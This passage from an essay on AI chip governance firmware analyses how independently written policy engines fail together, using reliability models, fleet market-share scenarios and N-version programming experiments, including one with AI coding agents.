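Forced diversity means requiring the teams to work differently rather than leaving it to chance. A regulator could require vendors to use different programming languages, compilers and testing tools, hire engineers with different backgrounds, or use different algorithms. For example, one engine might add up the operations in the log while another estimates them from power consumption and memory traffic. A mistake about returning data in the log would not affect the power estimate, though that method would miss other things.

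Competing vendors already differ in their processors and in-house tools. But their engineers may have gone to similar universities and used the same reference books, and they may use the same AI models to write code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that the benefit of voting depended much more on the choice of models than on the programming language. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found shared failures even across different languages and coding tools. So a rule that only requires different languages could achieve little.

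Forcing diversity can be sensible even when the covariance is positive. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) builds on Littlewood and Miller's result that if two programs built by method A fail together as often as two built by method B, a mixed pair fails together no more often than either matched pair. When the teams are isolated, this follows because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so the average of θ_A × θ_B cannot exceed the midpoint between the averages of θ_A² and θ_B². A regulator with no reason to prefer either method should therefore ask for one engine built by each.

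The condition about equal pairs matters. If method B's teams got returning data wrong 20% of the time, an A engine and a B engine would fail together on 200 cases per million, compared with 100 for two A engines. So making a vendor give up a good programming language just because a competitor uses it could easily do harm. Littlewood and colleagues add that managers seldom know where a method's blind spots are, which they would need to know to choose well.

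Majority votes are even less predictable. In a contrived example, three kinds of hard input each make up 0.5% of cases. Method A's programs always fail on kinds 1 and 2, method B's on 2 and 3, and method C's on 1 and 3. Any single program fails in 1% of cases, and so does a vote among three A programs. A vote among one program of each method fails in 1.5% of cases, because two of the three programs fail on every hard input. This shows why Littlewood and Miller could find no simple rule for the best mix of methods in a vote of three.

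### Pairing a complex engine with one that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a valid way to multiply probabilities for a system with two channels. The idea came from the safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor whose main protection software runs to about 100,000 lines. A much simpler hardwired system backs it up, and either one can shut the reactor down. The backup is simple enough that it might have no faults, which nobody could plausibly claim of the software.

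On a chip, program A would be a full policy engine and program B a small checker, and either could stop the work. Let *p*_A be the chance that A misses a violation, and *p*_B the chance that B contains any flaw that could ever make it miss one. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The system misses a violation only if A fails and B is imperfect. If A works or B is perfect, one of them stops the chip.
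2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is perfect is a fact about the whole program and does not change from one input to the next. Seeing A fail on a hard input is therefore no evidence about B.
4. The chance that the system misses a violation is therefore at most *p*_A × *p*_B.

Step 3 does not work for two ordinary engines. When one fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

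In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and doubts about one can affect the other. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the people who wrote B also misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby account for this with an extra term, *C*, for causes common to both programs. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *p*_A and 10⁻² for *p*_B. The bound is then 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or about 1 failure in 50,000 demands. Better programs would not lower it much further. If *p*_A and *p*_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but *C* would keep the total at about 10⁻⁵.

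*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) handles the assessor's doubts without this term. Littlewood and Rushby summarize the method as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that *p*_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸.

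The signature count that Petrie and Aarne set out in a couple of dozen lines is a good candidate for a part of governance firmware that could be simple enough, and a bare check of a FLOP total against the cap might be another. Guessing the type of workload from general patterns is not simple enough. The checker also needs its own count of operations, because if it takes the total from the complex engine, even a perfect checker will approve a wrong number.

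Since either program can stop the chip, the checker may also add false lockdowns. Littlewood and Rushby's formula multiplies the false alarm rate of the checker, B, by the chance that B is imperfect, then adds the result to A's false alarm rate. If a flawed checker would lock 1 compliant chip in 100, and there is a 1% chance that the checker has such a flaw, it adds on average 1 false lockdown per 10,000 cases.

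If every vendor uses the same checker, that average combines a 99% chance that the checker adds no false lockdowns with a 1% chance that it starts locking compliant chips from every vendor across the fleet. Missed violations are less of a concern, because a flaw in the checker lets a violation through only where the vendor's own engine also fails. A shared checker therefore needs especially strong evidence that it will not lock compliant chips.

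### Teams that communicate

All the formulas for pairs of ordinary engines assume isolated teams. Chip vendors would share a specification, a regulator and probably a deadline, and they would ask questions about unclear rules. Salako and Strigini extend the models to cover such common influences by adding another covariance for each input, which measures whether an influence makes both teams better or worse at the same time.

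A shared deadline can make joint failures more common even if neither engine is any worse on average. Suppose rushed teams get returning data wrong 18% of the time and unhurried teams 2%, and a team is as likely to be rushed as not, so the average is 10%. If each vendor's deadline varies independently, two engines fail together on 1% of the hard cases. If the regulator sets one deadline for everyone, they fail together on (0.18² + 0.02²) / 2, or 1.64%, which is a 64% increase.

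Shared tests have a similar effect. If a regulator tests two engines with the same cases, both may keep the flaws that those cases miss. Salako and Strigini show that when the vendors' development processes are alike, testing each engine with a separate set of cases, produced by the same method, is on average at least as good as using a shared set, and often better. Dropping the tests would also remove the shared influence, but would probably make each engine worse.

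Deciding whether to answer a vendor's question is harder. A clarification sent to every team can correct an error in the specification, but it can also give all the teams the same misconception. In the extreme case, after a clarification about returning data, either both teams get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose that before the clarification each team had a 10% chance of error, and the chance of a shared error was 1%. The clarification reduces shared errors only if it leaves the teams with less than a 1% chance of being wrong. If it leaves them with a 3% chance, each engine is more reliable, but the chance of a shared error triples. Salako and Strigini have no general rule for whether such communication helps.

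Differential testing also makes the engines that vendors ship less independent. In the running example, each engine fails on 1,000 cases per million and two fail together on 100. If engineers could compare the two engines on every possible case and correct every disagreement, both would fail on only those 100 cases. Shipping both would then be no safer than shipping one. Real tests cover only a fraction of the possible cases, so some separate failures would remain.

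### Inputs that change, and attackers who choose them

The models also assume that each kind of input keeps the same frequency. A new policy could change that suddenly, for example by allowing a style of training in which data constantly returns to its source. If half of all cases were of this kind, one engine in the running example would fail on 5% of cases and two would fail together on 0.5%.

Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, derive a limit on how often two separately written programs fail together. If the hardest input causes a share θ(hi) of possible programs to fail, two programs fail together at most θ(hi) times as often as one program fails, whatever the mix of inputs. If θ(hi) is 10%, a second program prevents at least 90% of the failures, on average. But if some input makes every program fail,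 θ(hi) is 1 and the limit guarantees no reduction in failures. Bishop and Strigini estimated from about 3,000 programs written for one simple problem that the hardest input made 23% fail, but they know of no credible way to make such an estimate for a specific safety system.

Attackers change the problem more fundamentally because they do not pick inputs at random. If a chip runs two engines, an attacker will look for any input on which both fail, however rarely it would come up by chance. Published source code, which the flexHEG designers want for good reasons, would let the attacker search offline.

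Suppose the specification has 20 places where a team has a 10% chance of leaving a usable flaw, and mistakes in one place don't affect the chance of mistakes in the others. One engine has an 88% chance of containing at least one flaw, and two engines have an 18% chance of sharing at least one. The second engine is still very useful, but the figure to quote to a government is the 18% chance of a shared flaw, not the 0.01% of random cases on which both engines would fail.

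The possibly perfect checker is especially valuable here. If an attacker finds a case that the complex engine always gets wrong, *p*_A is in effect 1, and Littlewood and Rushby's bound becomes roughly *p*_B, or 1% with their figures. That is far worse than 1 in 50,000, but there is still a 99% chance that no input will get past the checker.

### When the specification is wrong

Even a perfect checker can only check a program against the requirements people give it. If a requirement is wrong, every team that follows the specification will fail on the inputs it affects, so Eckhardt and Lee's θ, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, is 1 for those inputs.

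Littlewood and Rushby describe how this happened on an Airbus A340 in 2005. Two engines lost power because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for moving fuel between tanks, and the one judged healthier could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The designers' mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer was built into the requirements for both the pumping and the warning.

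As a remedy, Littlewood and Rushby propose having the simple program check the condition that matters for safety, such as whether each tank has enough fuel, instead of the complex program's detailed requirements. The equivalent on an AI chip would be to check whether the whole training run has stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, not just whether each log entry follows the logging rules.

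## What a fleet loses when one implementation fails

A bug in a policy engine can affect every chip that runs it, so the damage depends on what share of the world's accelerators use that engine. Suppose vendor A's chips supply 60% of a fleet's computing power, vendor B's 25% and vendor C's 15%, and each engine has a 2% chance per year of a bug that locks all the chips running it. These numbers are illustrative. Petrie and Aarne want false positives to be rare but don't say how rare.

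If the vendors share one engine, there is a 2% chance each year of losing the whole fleet, so the expected annual loss is 2% of the fleet. With three separate engines, the expected annual loss is 0.02 × 60% + 0.02 × 25% + 0.02 × 15%, which is also 2%. The total is the same even if the engines tend to fail together, because expected losses add up whether or not the failures are related. Separate engines lower the expected loss only if they are individually less likely to fail than the shared one.

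They do change how the losses are distributed. If the three engines fail independently, the yearly chances are:

| Share of the fleet that locks | Engines that fail | One shared engine | Three separate engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 98% | 94.12% |
| 15% | C | – | 1.92% |
| 25% | B | – | 1.92% |
| 40% | B and C | – | 0.04% |
| 60% | A | – | 1.92% |
| 75% or 85% | A and one other | – | 0.08% |
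| 100% | All | 2% | 0.0008% |

The annual chance that some part of the fleet locks rises from 2% to 5.9%, or from once every 50 years to about once every 17. The chance of losing the whole fleet falls from 2% to 8 in a million. But the chance of losing more than half stays at 2%, because A's failure alone is enough to cause that.

To lower that last figure, A would have to put different engines on its own chips. If A wrote two independent engines and gave each to half of its customers, no single bug could lock more than 30% of the fleet. The chance of losing more than half the fleet would fall to 0.12%, but the chance of some outage would rise again, to 7.8%. A new vendor that took customers only from B and C would not help, because A would still have 60% of the fleet.

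"More than half" is an arbitrary threshold, though. If A's share fell from 51% to 49%, the chance of losing more than half would drop from 2% to 0.12%, yet A's failure would lock almost as many chips as before. A threshold matters when crossing it triggers something, as on the Ethereum blockchain, whose rules give special weight to one third and two thirds of the network. Nothing comparable is triggered when the share of the world's AI chips that have stopped passes one half.

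### When all three engines share a cause of failure

The figure of 8 in a million is far too optimistic. Separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and the vendors may also share a policy file, a compiler or a root of trust. Suppose that a tenth of each engine's failures come from a cause that affects all three. Each engine still has a 2% chance of failing per year, but 0.2% now comes from the common cause and about 1.8% from the engine's own bugs. (Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model.)

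The chance of losing the whole fleet is then about 0.002 + 0.018³, or 0.2%, which is 250 times the figure for independent engines. The common cause accounts for 99.7% of that risk, so the risk would still be 0.2% even if the vendors removed every bug that was theirs alone. Coincidental separate failures would become the larger risk only if the common cause were behind fewer than about 1 in 2,500 failures, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could establish that.

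Separate engines are still ten times better than a shared one on this measure. But a regulator who wants to know the size of the gain needs to estimate how much the vendors have in common, because the number of engines is a very poor guide to it.

A failure outside the chips can disable several vendors' chips at once. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep an accelerator running. If all three vendors' chips need authorisation from the same regulator, a long enough outage at the regulator locks the whole fleet.

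Vendors can also limit the damage by sending each update to a few chips first. Suppose four out of five lockdown bugs show up as soon as a chip installs the update, and vendors always start with 5% of their chips. With a single shared engine, the chance of losing the whole fleet falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the expected loss falls from 2% to about 0.5%. Unlike separate engines, a staged release lowers the average loss. It can also catch a mistaken policy file that would defeat every correct engine. It will not catch a bug triggered only by a rare workload or a particular date, and a ten-minute update cycle of the kind Dalrymple wanted would leave little time for a staged release.

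### Actual market shares

The real market has more vendors than the example but is no less concentrated. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives estimated sales for each quarter. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. The estimates through September 2025 add up as follows:

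| Chip designer | H100-equivalents sold | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.7 million | 64% |
| Google | 2.8 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 1.5 million | 9% |
| AMD | 1.0 million | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.6 million | 3% |

Nvidia's lead has since grown slightly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026, updated in November) puts Nvidia's share of computing capacity at over 66% at the end of 2025, with Google second.

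Amazon's 9% is probably too high. The quarterly estimates imply that it shipped 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but Amazon disclosed that it had deployed only 1.4 million by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That would put its share nearer 5% or 6%. Nvidia's majority is much more certain. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it, and even if Nvidia sold a third fewer chips than the table shows, it would still have about 55%.

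Suppose each of these five designers writes its own engine, with the same independent 2% risk. The chance of some outage rises to 9.6%, and the chance of losing the entire fleet is about 3 in a billion, though a common cause would raise that last figure by an even larger factor than before. The chance of losing more than half the fleet is still 2%, because that requires the largest designer's engine to fail. The other four designers together have only 36% of the fleet.

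One way to compare such fleets is to square each vendor's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. The result is the number of equally sized vendors that would spread the risk equally well. It is 1 / (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²), or 2.2, for the invented fleet of three, and also 2.2 for the real market of five. The small vendors therefore add very little diversification, although someone has to check a lot more code.

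This could change fairly quickly. Google's chips are the main challenger to Nvidia's. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which helps produce Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. But Nvidia accounted for over 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents installed at the end of 2025. If the world's fleet grew to 50 million, Nvidia would fall below half only if it supplied less than 40% of the new capacity.

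Chip designers' shares may also be the wrong ones to use, since the engine could belong to the network controller's maker. Putting the firmware in the network controller could split Nvidia's 64% share among several implementations without Nvidia writing a second one.

Vendors' shares also vary by country. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as their main source that year. With separate engines, a bug in Nvidia's would therefore stop most American AI work while much of China's continued. A bug in a shared engine would stop all AI work in both countries at once, a greater total loss but one that would not change the balance between them. That may favour a shared engine in a treaty between rivals.

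### An operator with one vendor's chips

An operator that uses only A's chips has a 2% chance per year of losing all of them, whether the three vendors share an engine or each writes its own, because B's and C's engines never run on this operator's machines.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, most of them from Nvidia. A lockdown bug in Nvidia's engine would have stopped nearly everything OpenAI did, even if every other vendor had its own engine.

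Google's fleet is more mixed, but the mix would give it little protection. Google's own TPUs made up almost 4 million of its 5 million or so H100-equivalents, so a bug in the TPU engine would lock nearly 80% of its capacity. Anthropic would have been better protected. Amazon's Trainium chips made up about half of Anthropic's computing power by electricity use, and TPUs and Nvidia GPUs made up the rest. Anthropic would have faced a higher chance of some outage than OpenAI, but very little chance of losing everything to unrelated bugs. Even so, a training run usually uses one type of chip, and other chips elsewhere would not keep that run going.

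OpenAI has started to diversify its chip suppliers. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first custom chip, and Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI* that OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs. OpenAI presumably wants more chips and better prices, but the purchases would also make it less dependent on any one vendor's firmware.

Diversity does give a customer with only A's chips one indirect benefit, because after a lockdown the customer can try to rent B's or C's chips. It would have to adapt its software to them and compete with A's other customers for capacity that was already scarce.

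An operator's own risk is 2% whichever vendor it picks, so it has no reason to pay extra for an unpopular engine. But if every operator picks the popular one, a failure stops all their chips on the same day, and nobody has any to rent. This is an externality, so a regulator who wants a more even mix of engines will probably have to require it or pay for it.

### When a large outage is worth preventing

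The expected loss is 2% either way, so the case for separate engines depends on whether one large outage does more harm than several small ones with the same total. It probably does, because owners can move urgent work to the other 85% of chips when 15% stop, but have nowhere to move it when all of them stop.

If harm grows with the square of the share lost, losing the whole fleet is four times as bad as losing half, and separate engines cut the average harm in the three-vendor example by 54%. If every outage instead brings the same fixed cost, such as an emergency audit, separate engines are worse because they cause three times as many outages on average when the failures are independent.

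Another way to price correlation is to consider an insurer that covers the whole fleet and wants less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of running out of money.

- With a shared engine, it needs enough to pay for the entire fleet, because the chance of a total loss is 2%.
- With three independent engines, it needs enough for 60%. The chance of a larger loss is only 0.08%.
- With the common cause behind a tenth of failures, it again needs enough for the entire fleet, because the chance of a total loss is 0.2%.

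A fairly small common cause therefore removes the whole benefit for this insurer. An insurer that accepted a 1 in 200 chance could still manage with 60%, so the value of diversity also depends on how rare a disaster people want to guard against.

### When the weakest engine decides the outcome

With enforcement, the worry is that someone will find a flaw and use it to make chips ignore the rules. Suppose each engine has a 10% chance, in a given year, of containing a flaw that an attacker can exploit:

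| | One shared engine | Three separate engines |
|---|---|---|
| Some chips are ungovernable | 10% | 27% |
| More than half are ungovernable | 10% | 10% |
| All chips are ungovernable | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average share of the fleet exposed | 10% | 10% |

The arithmetic is the same as for lockdowns, but an attacker can choose which chips to use. A 27% chance that some chips are ungovernable is close to a 27% chance of a successful attack if the attacker can do everything it wants on those chips.

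One compromised device may be enough to steal an AI model, but the thief still has to get the model onto a chip with a flawed engine. A developer that keeps its most valuable models on A's chips is exposed only to A's flaws, so its risk is 10% rather than 27%. A developer that serves the same model from all three vendors' chips has a 27% risk.

Breaking a cap on large training runs takes thousands of chips, but that is a tiny part of the fleet. An H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, it performs about 6 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so about 16,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Those chips have 0.1% of the computing power in the table of market shares. Even Huawei, the smallest vendor in the table, had sold about 35 times as much computing power as those chips provide.

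So a flaw in the smallest vendor's engine would be enough to break a 10²⁶ FLOP cap, if an attacker could collect that many of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved far more than that into China by the end of 2025, between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

A higher cap would change this. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days would take about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, more than either AMD or Huawei had sold in total. An attacker would therefore need a flaw in Nvidia's or Google's engine, or in those of several smaller vendors. Separate engines help to enforce a cap only when violating it takes more chips than the weakest vendors can supply.

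Preventing every violation is what economists call a weakest-link problem, which affects where security money should go. Say the three engines have a 2%, a 5% and a 30% chance of an exploitable flaw. The chance that at least one is flawed is 35%. Making the best engine perfect would lower that only to 33%, whereas improving the worst from 30% to 10% would lower it to 16%. But the worst engine may well belong to a small vendor with the least money to spend on it.

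A shared engine avoids this problem and may also be better written, since vendors can pool their reviewers. If pooling halved the chance of a flaw to 5%, the average share of the fleet exposed would also fall to 5%, compared with 10% for separate engines. Separate engines would still be better only on the chance of total exposure, which would be 0.1%, compared with 5% for the shared engine.

Separate engines give a regulator more options once a flaw is found. If the flaw is in C's engine, the regulator can suspend C's chips until C repairs it, which takes 15% of the fleet offline. With a shared engine, the regulator has to suspend every chip or leave every chip exposed. A flaw in A's engine would put the regulator in nearly the same position, because few governments would switch off 60% of their computing power as a precaution. A chip with a bad enough flaw might also fail to respond to the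 order to stop, and then the regulator would have to ask data centres to disconnect it.

### Running several engines on every chip

The other way to use three engines is to install all of them on every chip and combine their decisions. The chip can require all three to permit a workload, let it run if any one of them permits it, or go with the majority.

The table is still based on a 2% yearly chance that an engine wrongly locks and a 10% chance that it has an exploitable flaw. In the columns with a common cause, a tenth of the wrongful locks and a tenth of the exploitable flaws come from a cause that affects all three engines.

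| Rule on the chip | Wrongful lockdown, independent engines | Wrongful lockdown, common cause | Attacker gets through, independent engines | Attacker gets through, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engine | 2% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| All three must permit | 5.9% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Any one may permit | 0.0008% | 0.2% | 27% | 26% |
| Two of three must permit | 0.12% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 3.3% |

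Only the majority rule improves on a single engine in every column. The other two rules each reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Requiring all three engines to permit a workload makes wrongful lockdowns more common, as in Aarne and Petrie's two-bloc design.

The figures for attackers are somewhat pessimistic because they assume an attacker can exploit flaws in two engines with the same workload. In practice, one flaw may need a very large data transfer and the other a very small one, in which case the attacker can't use them together.

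These percentages apply to the whole fleet if every vendor installs the same three engines. If all three must permit a chip to run, the chance that every chip in the world locks is 5.9% each year. With one engine per vendor, the chance of an outage is also 5.9%, but it would usually affect only one vendor's chips. The expected loss with three shared engines is 5.9% of the fleet, almost three times the loss with one engine per vendor.

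The majority rule lowers the expected loss from 2% to 0.12%, or to 0.3% if some failures have a common cause. Spreading the engines across vendors left the expected loss unchanged. However, the majority rule requires every chip to run three engines and each vendor to accept code it did not write.

The majority rule also needs a program to count the votes. If that program has a 0.5% chance per year of locking the chip, the total yearly chance of a lockout rises from 0.3% to about 0.8%, so the program should be as simple as possible. If all vendors use the same one, a fault in it could disable the whole fleet.

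With the common cause included, requiring all three engines to agree lowers the chance of a successful attack by 2.2 percentage points compared with the majority rule, but raises the chance of a lockdown by 5.2 points. The stricter rule is therefore better only if a successful attack does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as wrongly locking the fleet.

A chip could vary how many of its three engines must agree, depending on the decision. It could require all three to agree before it sends a model's weights out of a data centre, since nobody can undo a theft and a delay of a few hours would do little damage. A majority could decide whether a large training run may continue. For a small job that serves a hospital, permission from any one engine might be enough. The engines would still need to tell these cases apart, and an attacker would try to make a forbidden job look like the hospital's.

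## Controlled experiments with independently written programs

Three engines on a chip can correct one another only when they make different mistakes. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how often the mistakes differ by having many programmers write the same program separately and running all the programs on the same inputs. Most later work starts from Knight and Leveson's experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

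### Twenty-seven programs for a missile launcher

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 points from a radar, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and outputs whether to launch an interceptor. Parameters set the radius and determine which conditions count. A policy engine would also apply adjustable rules to data and return a yes or a no.

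An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before they began. They told the students not to discuss the work, and answered questions by email. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed shared mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, and 240 of them were intermediate results.

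Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, far too many to be chance if the programs failed independently. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on Shape of Code, a blog about software engineering data.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
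|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Different universities did not help. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one program from Irvine failed on every one of those 323 inputs.

For AI chips, an input on which several programs fail corresponds to a policy or workload that several vendors' chips get wrong. If 27 vendors had equal shares of the fleet and each used one of these programs, the two worst inputs would each have caused failures on 30% of all chips. That is much more than we would expect if the programs failed independently, but a failure in a single shared engine would have affected all of them. Policies are more worrying than workloads because a policy reaches every chip at roughly the same time, while a workload affects only the customers who run it.

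### How different mistakes fail on the same input

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One of these shared faults was a mistake in simple geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked only for 0. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

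Programs with the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs, though. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This mistake made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail this way.

Apparently different errors can also make programs fail on the same inputs, and this is harder to guard against. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures back to the code and found that this happened because some special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution. On a chip, one engine might count returning data twice because it keeps a running total, while another might crash when it finds its own accelerator already listed in an incoming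 log. An auditor reading the two programs would see two unrelated bugs, yet both would appear whenever data returned to its source. So a regulator who wants to know whether two engines are likely to fail together has to run them on the same cases, not just compare their source code.

Brilliant and colleagues also concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce such failures.

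### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen in the 1970s, and from three of his former students. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

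On quality, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while those in one of the UCLA experiments failed on 27%, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The critics had also reported that identical faults were rare in their own later work. Knight and Leveson replied that the reliability of a vote depends on whether failures coincide, which the critics had not tested. A separate NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities did test this, and also found that the programs did not fail independently.

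The critics had a better case when they called the problem small, since its specification was six pages long and one of their own was 64. But Knight and Leveson noted that the longer specification told programmers which algorithms and variables to use, which made the programs more alike. A precise specification for counting FLOP would likewise leave less room for misreading but lead every vendor towards the same design.

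Another objection came from Mark Joseph, one of the former students. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if most of its programs make the same error, so Knight and Leveson should not have counted every case in which most programs failed. They answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. The objection makes little difference for a policy engine that can only answer "proceed" or "stop", because two engines that are both wrong must have given the same wrong answer.

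Knight and Leveson were right that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently. They never said the technique was useless. Their critics' idea that better development would reduce shared failures was reasonable, but they had no data to support it at the time.

### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Majority voting reduced failures 19-fold on the 27 programs, even though they did not fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a single program failed on average on 698 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 37. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million.

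Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued from such evidence that several ordinary versions are better than one excellent version. A company could spend the budget for three programs on a single better one. To match the three programs voting in this experiment, that program would have to be 19 times as reliable as an ordinary one, and Hatton did not think developers could yet achieve that. He also expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs improved.

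Littlewood and colleagues tested that last step by removing the worst programs from the data, to imitate a better development process. The gain from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after they removed four programs, but rose to 92-fold after they removed fifteen. In the NASA experiment, the programs ran under six operating conditions. Voting brought a twofold gain in the condition where single programs were most reliable, and a 64-fold gain in one of the conditions where they failed most. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict whether voting will help a particular system more or less as its programs become more reliable. That is a serious problem for Hatton's argument, because governance firmware would have to be among the more reliable kinds of software.

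Hatton's argument also applies only to redundancy inside a chip. It supports putting all three versions on every chip, but counts slightly against one version per vendor, because vendors that pooled their budgets could give every customer a better engine.

### Larger groups of programs

Twenty-seven programs are too few to say much about diversity in general. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) used 36,123 programs written to a single specification. They came from the Online Judge, a website where people worldwide submit solutions to programming problems. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), used the same site to study many more problems.

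The thesis shows that programmers make some mistakes much more often than others. One problem asks how many steps a whole number takes to reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Among 8,069 incorrect first attempts, van der Meulen found 1,012 different sets of failing inputs, but only a few of these sets were common.

For reliable programs, adding a second program cut failures by a factor of about 100 on average, if a pair counts as failing only when both programs fail. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. As programs improved, their remaining failures became more alike, so the gain fell further short of what independence would give. Vendors can therefore expect less from a second engine once both have been heavily tested.

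Using different programming languages helped only a little. Pascal programmers made almost no mistakes in a common type of loop that C and C++ programmers often got wrong, but van der Meulen found no other striking difference in the types of fault. The choice of language can prevent mistakes caused by notation, but not those caused by misunderstanding geometry or how to handle data that returns to its source.

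*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reported the most encouraging results. In this Hong Kong experiment, 34 teams of four undergraduates wrote the same program as in the NASA experiment. The program calculates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may be broken. After about 1,200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran the programs on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty programs never failed. The other four failed 4,731 times in total, but two failed together on only 57 inputs, and three never failed together.

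Multiplying the four programs' failure rates predicts about 63 inputs with coincident failures, so 57 is close to what independence would give. Four failing programs are a small sample, but the result supports the critics' view that a clean specification and thorough tests can remove many shared mistakes. Four teams forgot to trim the sensor readings to 12 bits, a mistake 11 teams in the NASA project had made 17 years earlier, but the acceptance tests caught it. The simplest part of the program, which ran the display, had more shared faults than any other part, perhaps because the teams paid it less attention.

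A majority vote among three versions was about 460 times as reliable as one program, by far the largest gain in these experiments. Counting every possible trio gives 0.3 failures per 100,000 inputs, compared with 139 for one program. Cai and colleagues estimate a gain of 900 to 20,000 times, which is too high for a majority vote. They spread the 57 shared failures over all 5,984 possible trios as though each pair of programs belonged to only one trio, when each belongs to 32.

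### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the missile-launch experiment in June 2026 with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), using five harnesses, the programs that let a model edit files and run code. For each of the 69 combinations, an agent tried to write one program from the original specification. Twelve agents did not deliver the required program, five delivered one that crashed at once, and four delivered one that gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then tested the other 48 programs on a million random inputs.

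Twenty-seven of these programs never failed, a much larger share than among the students' programs. The worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115 if they had failed independently. Within each language, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

The number 419 recurs because 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. That is the only explanation consistent with the counts of matching pairs and failed votes. Sixteen of the 18 failed on no other inputs. They came from several harnesses and all three languages, so programs that seemed very different behaved identically.

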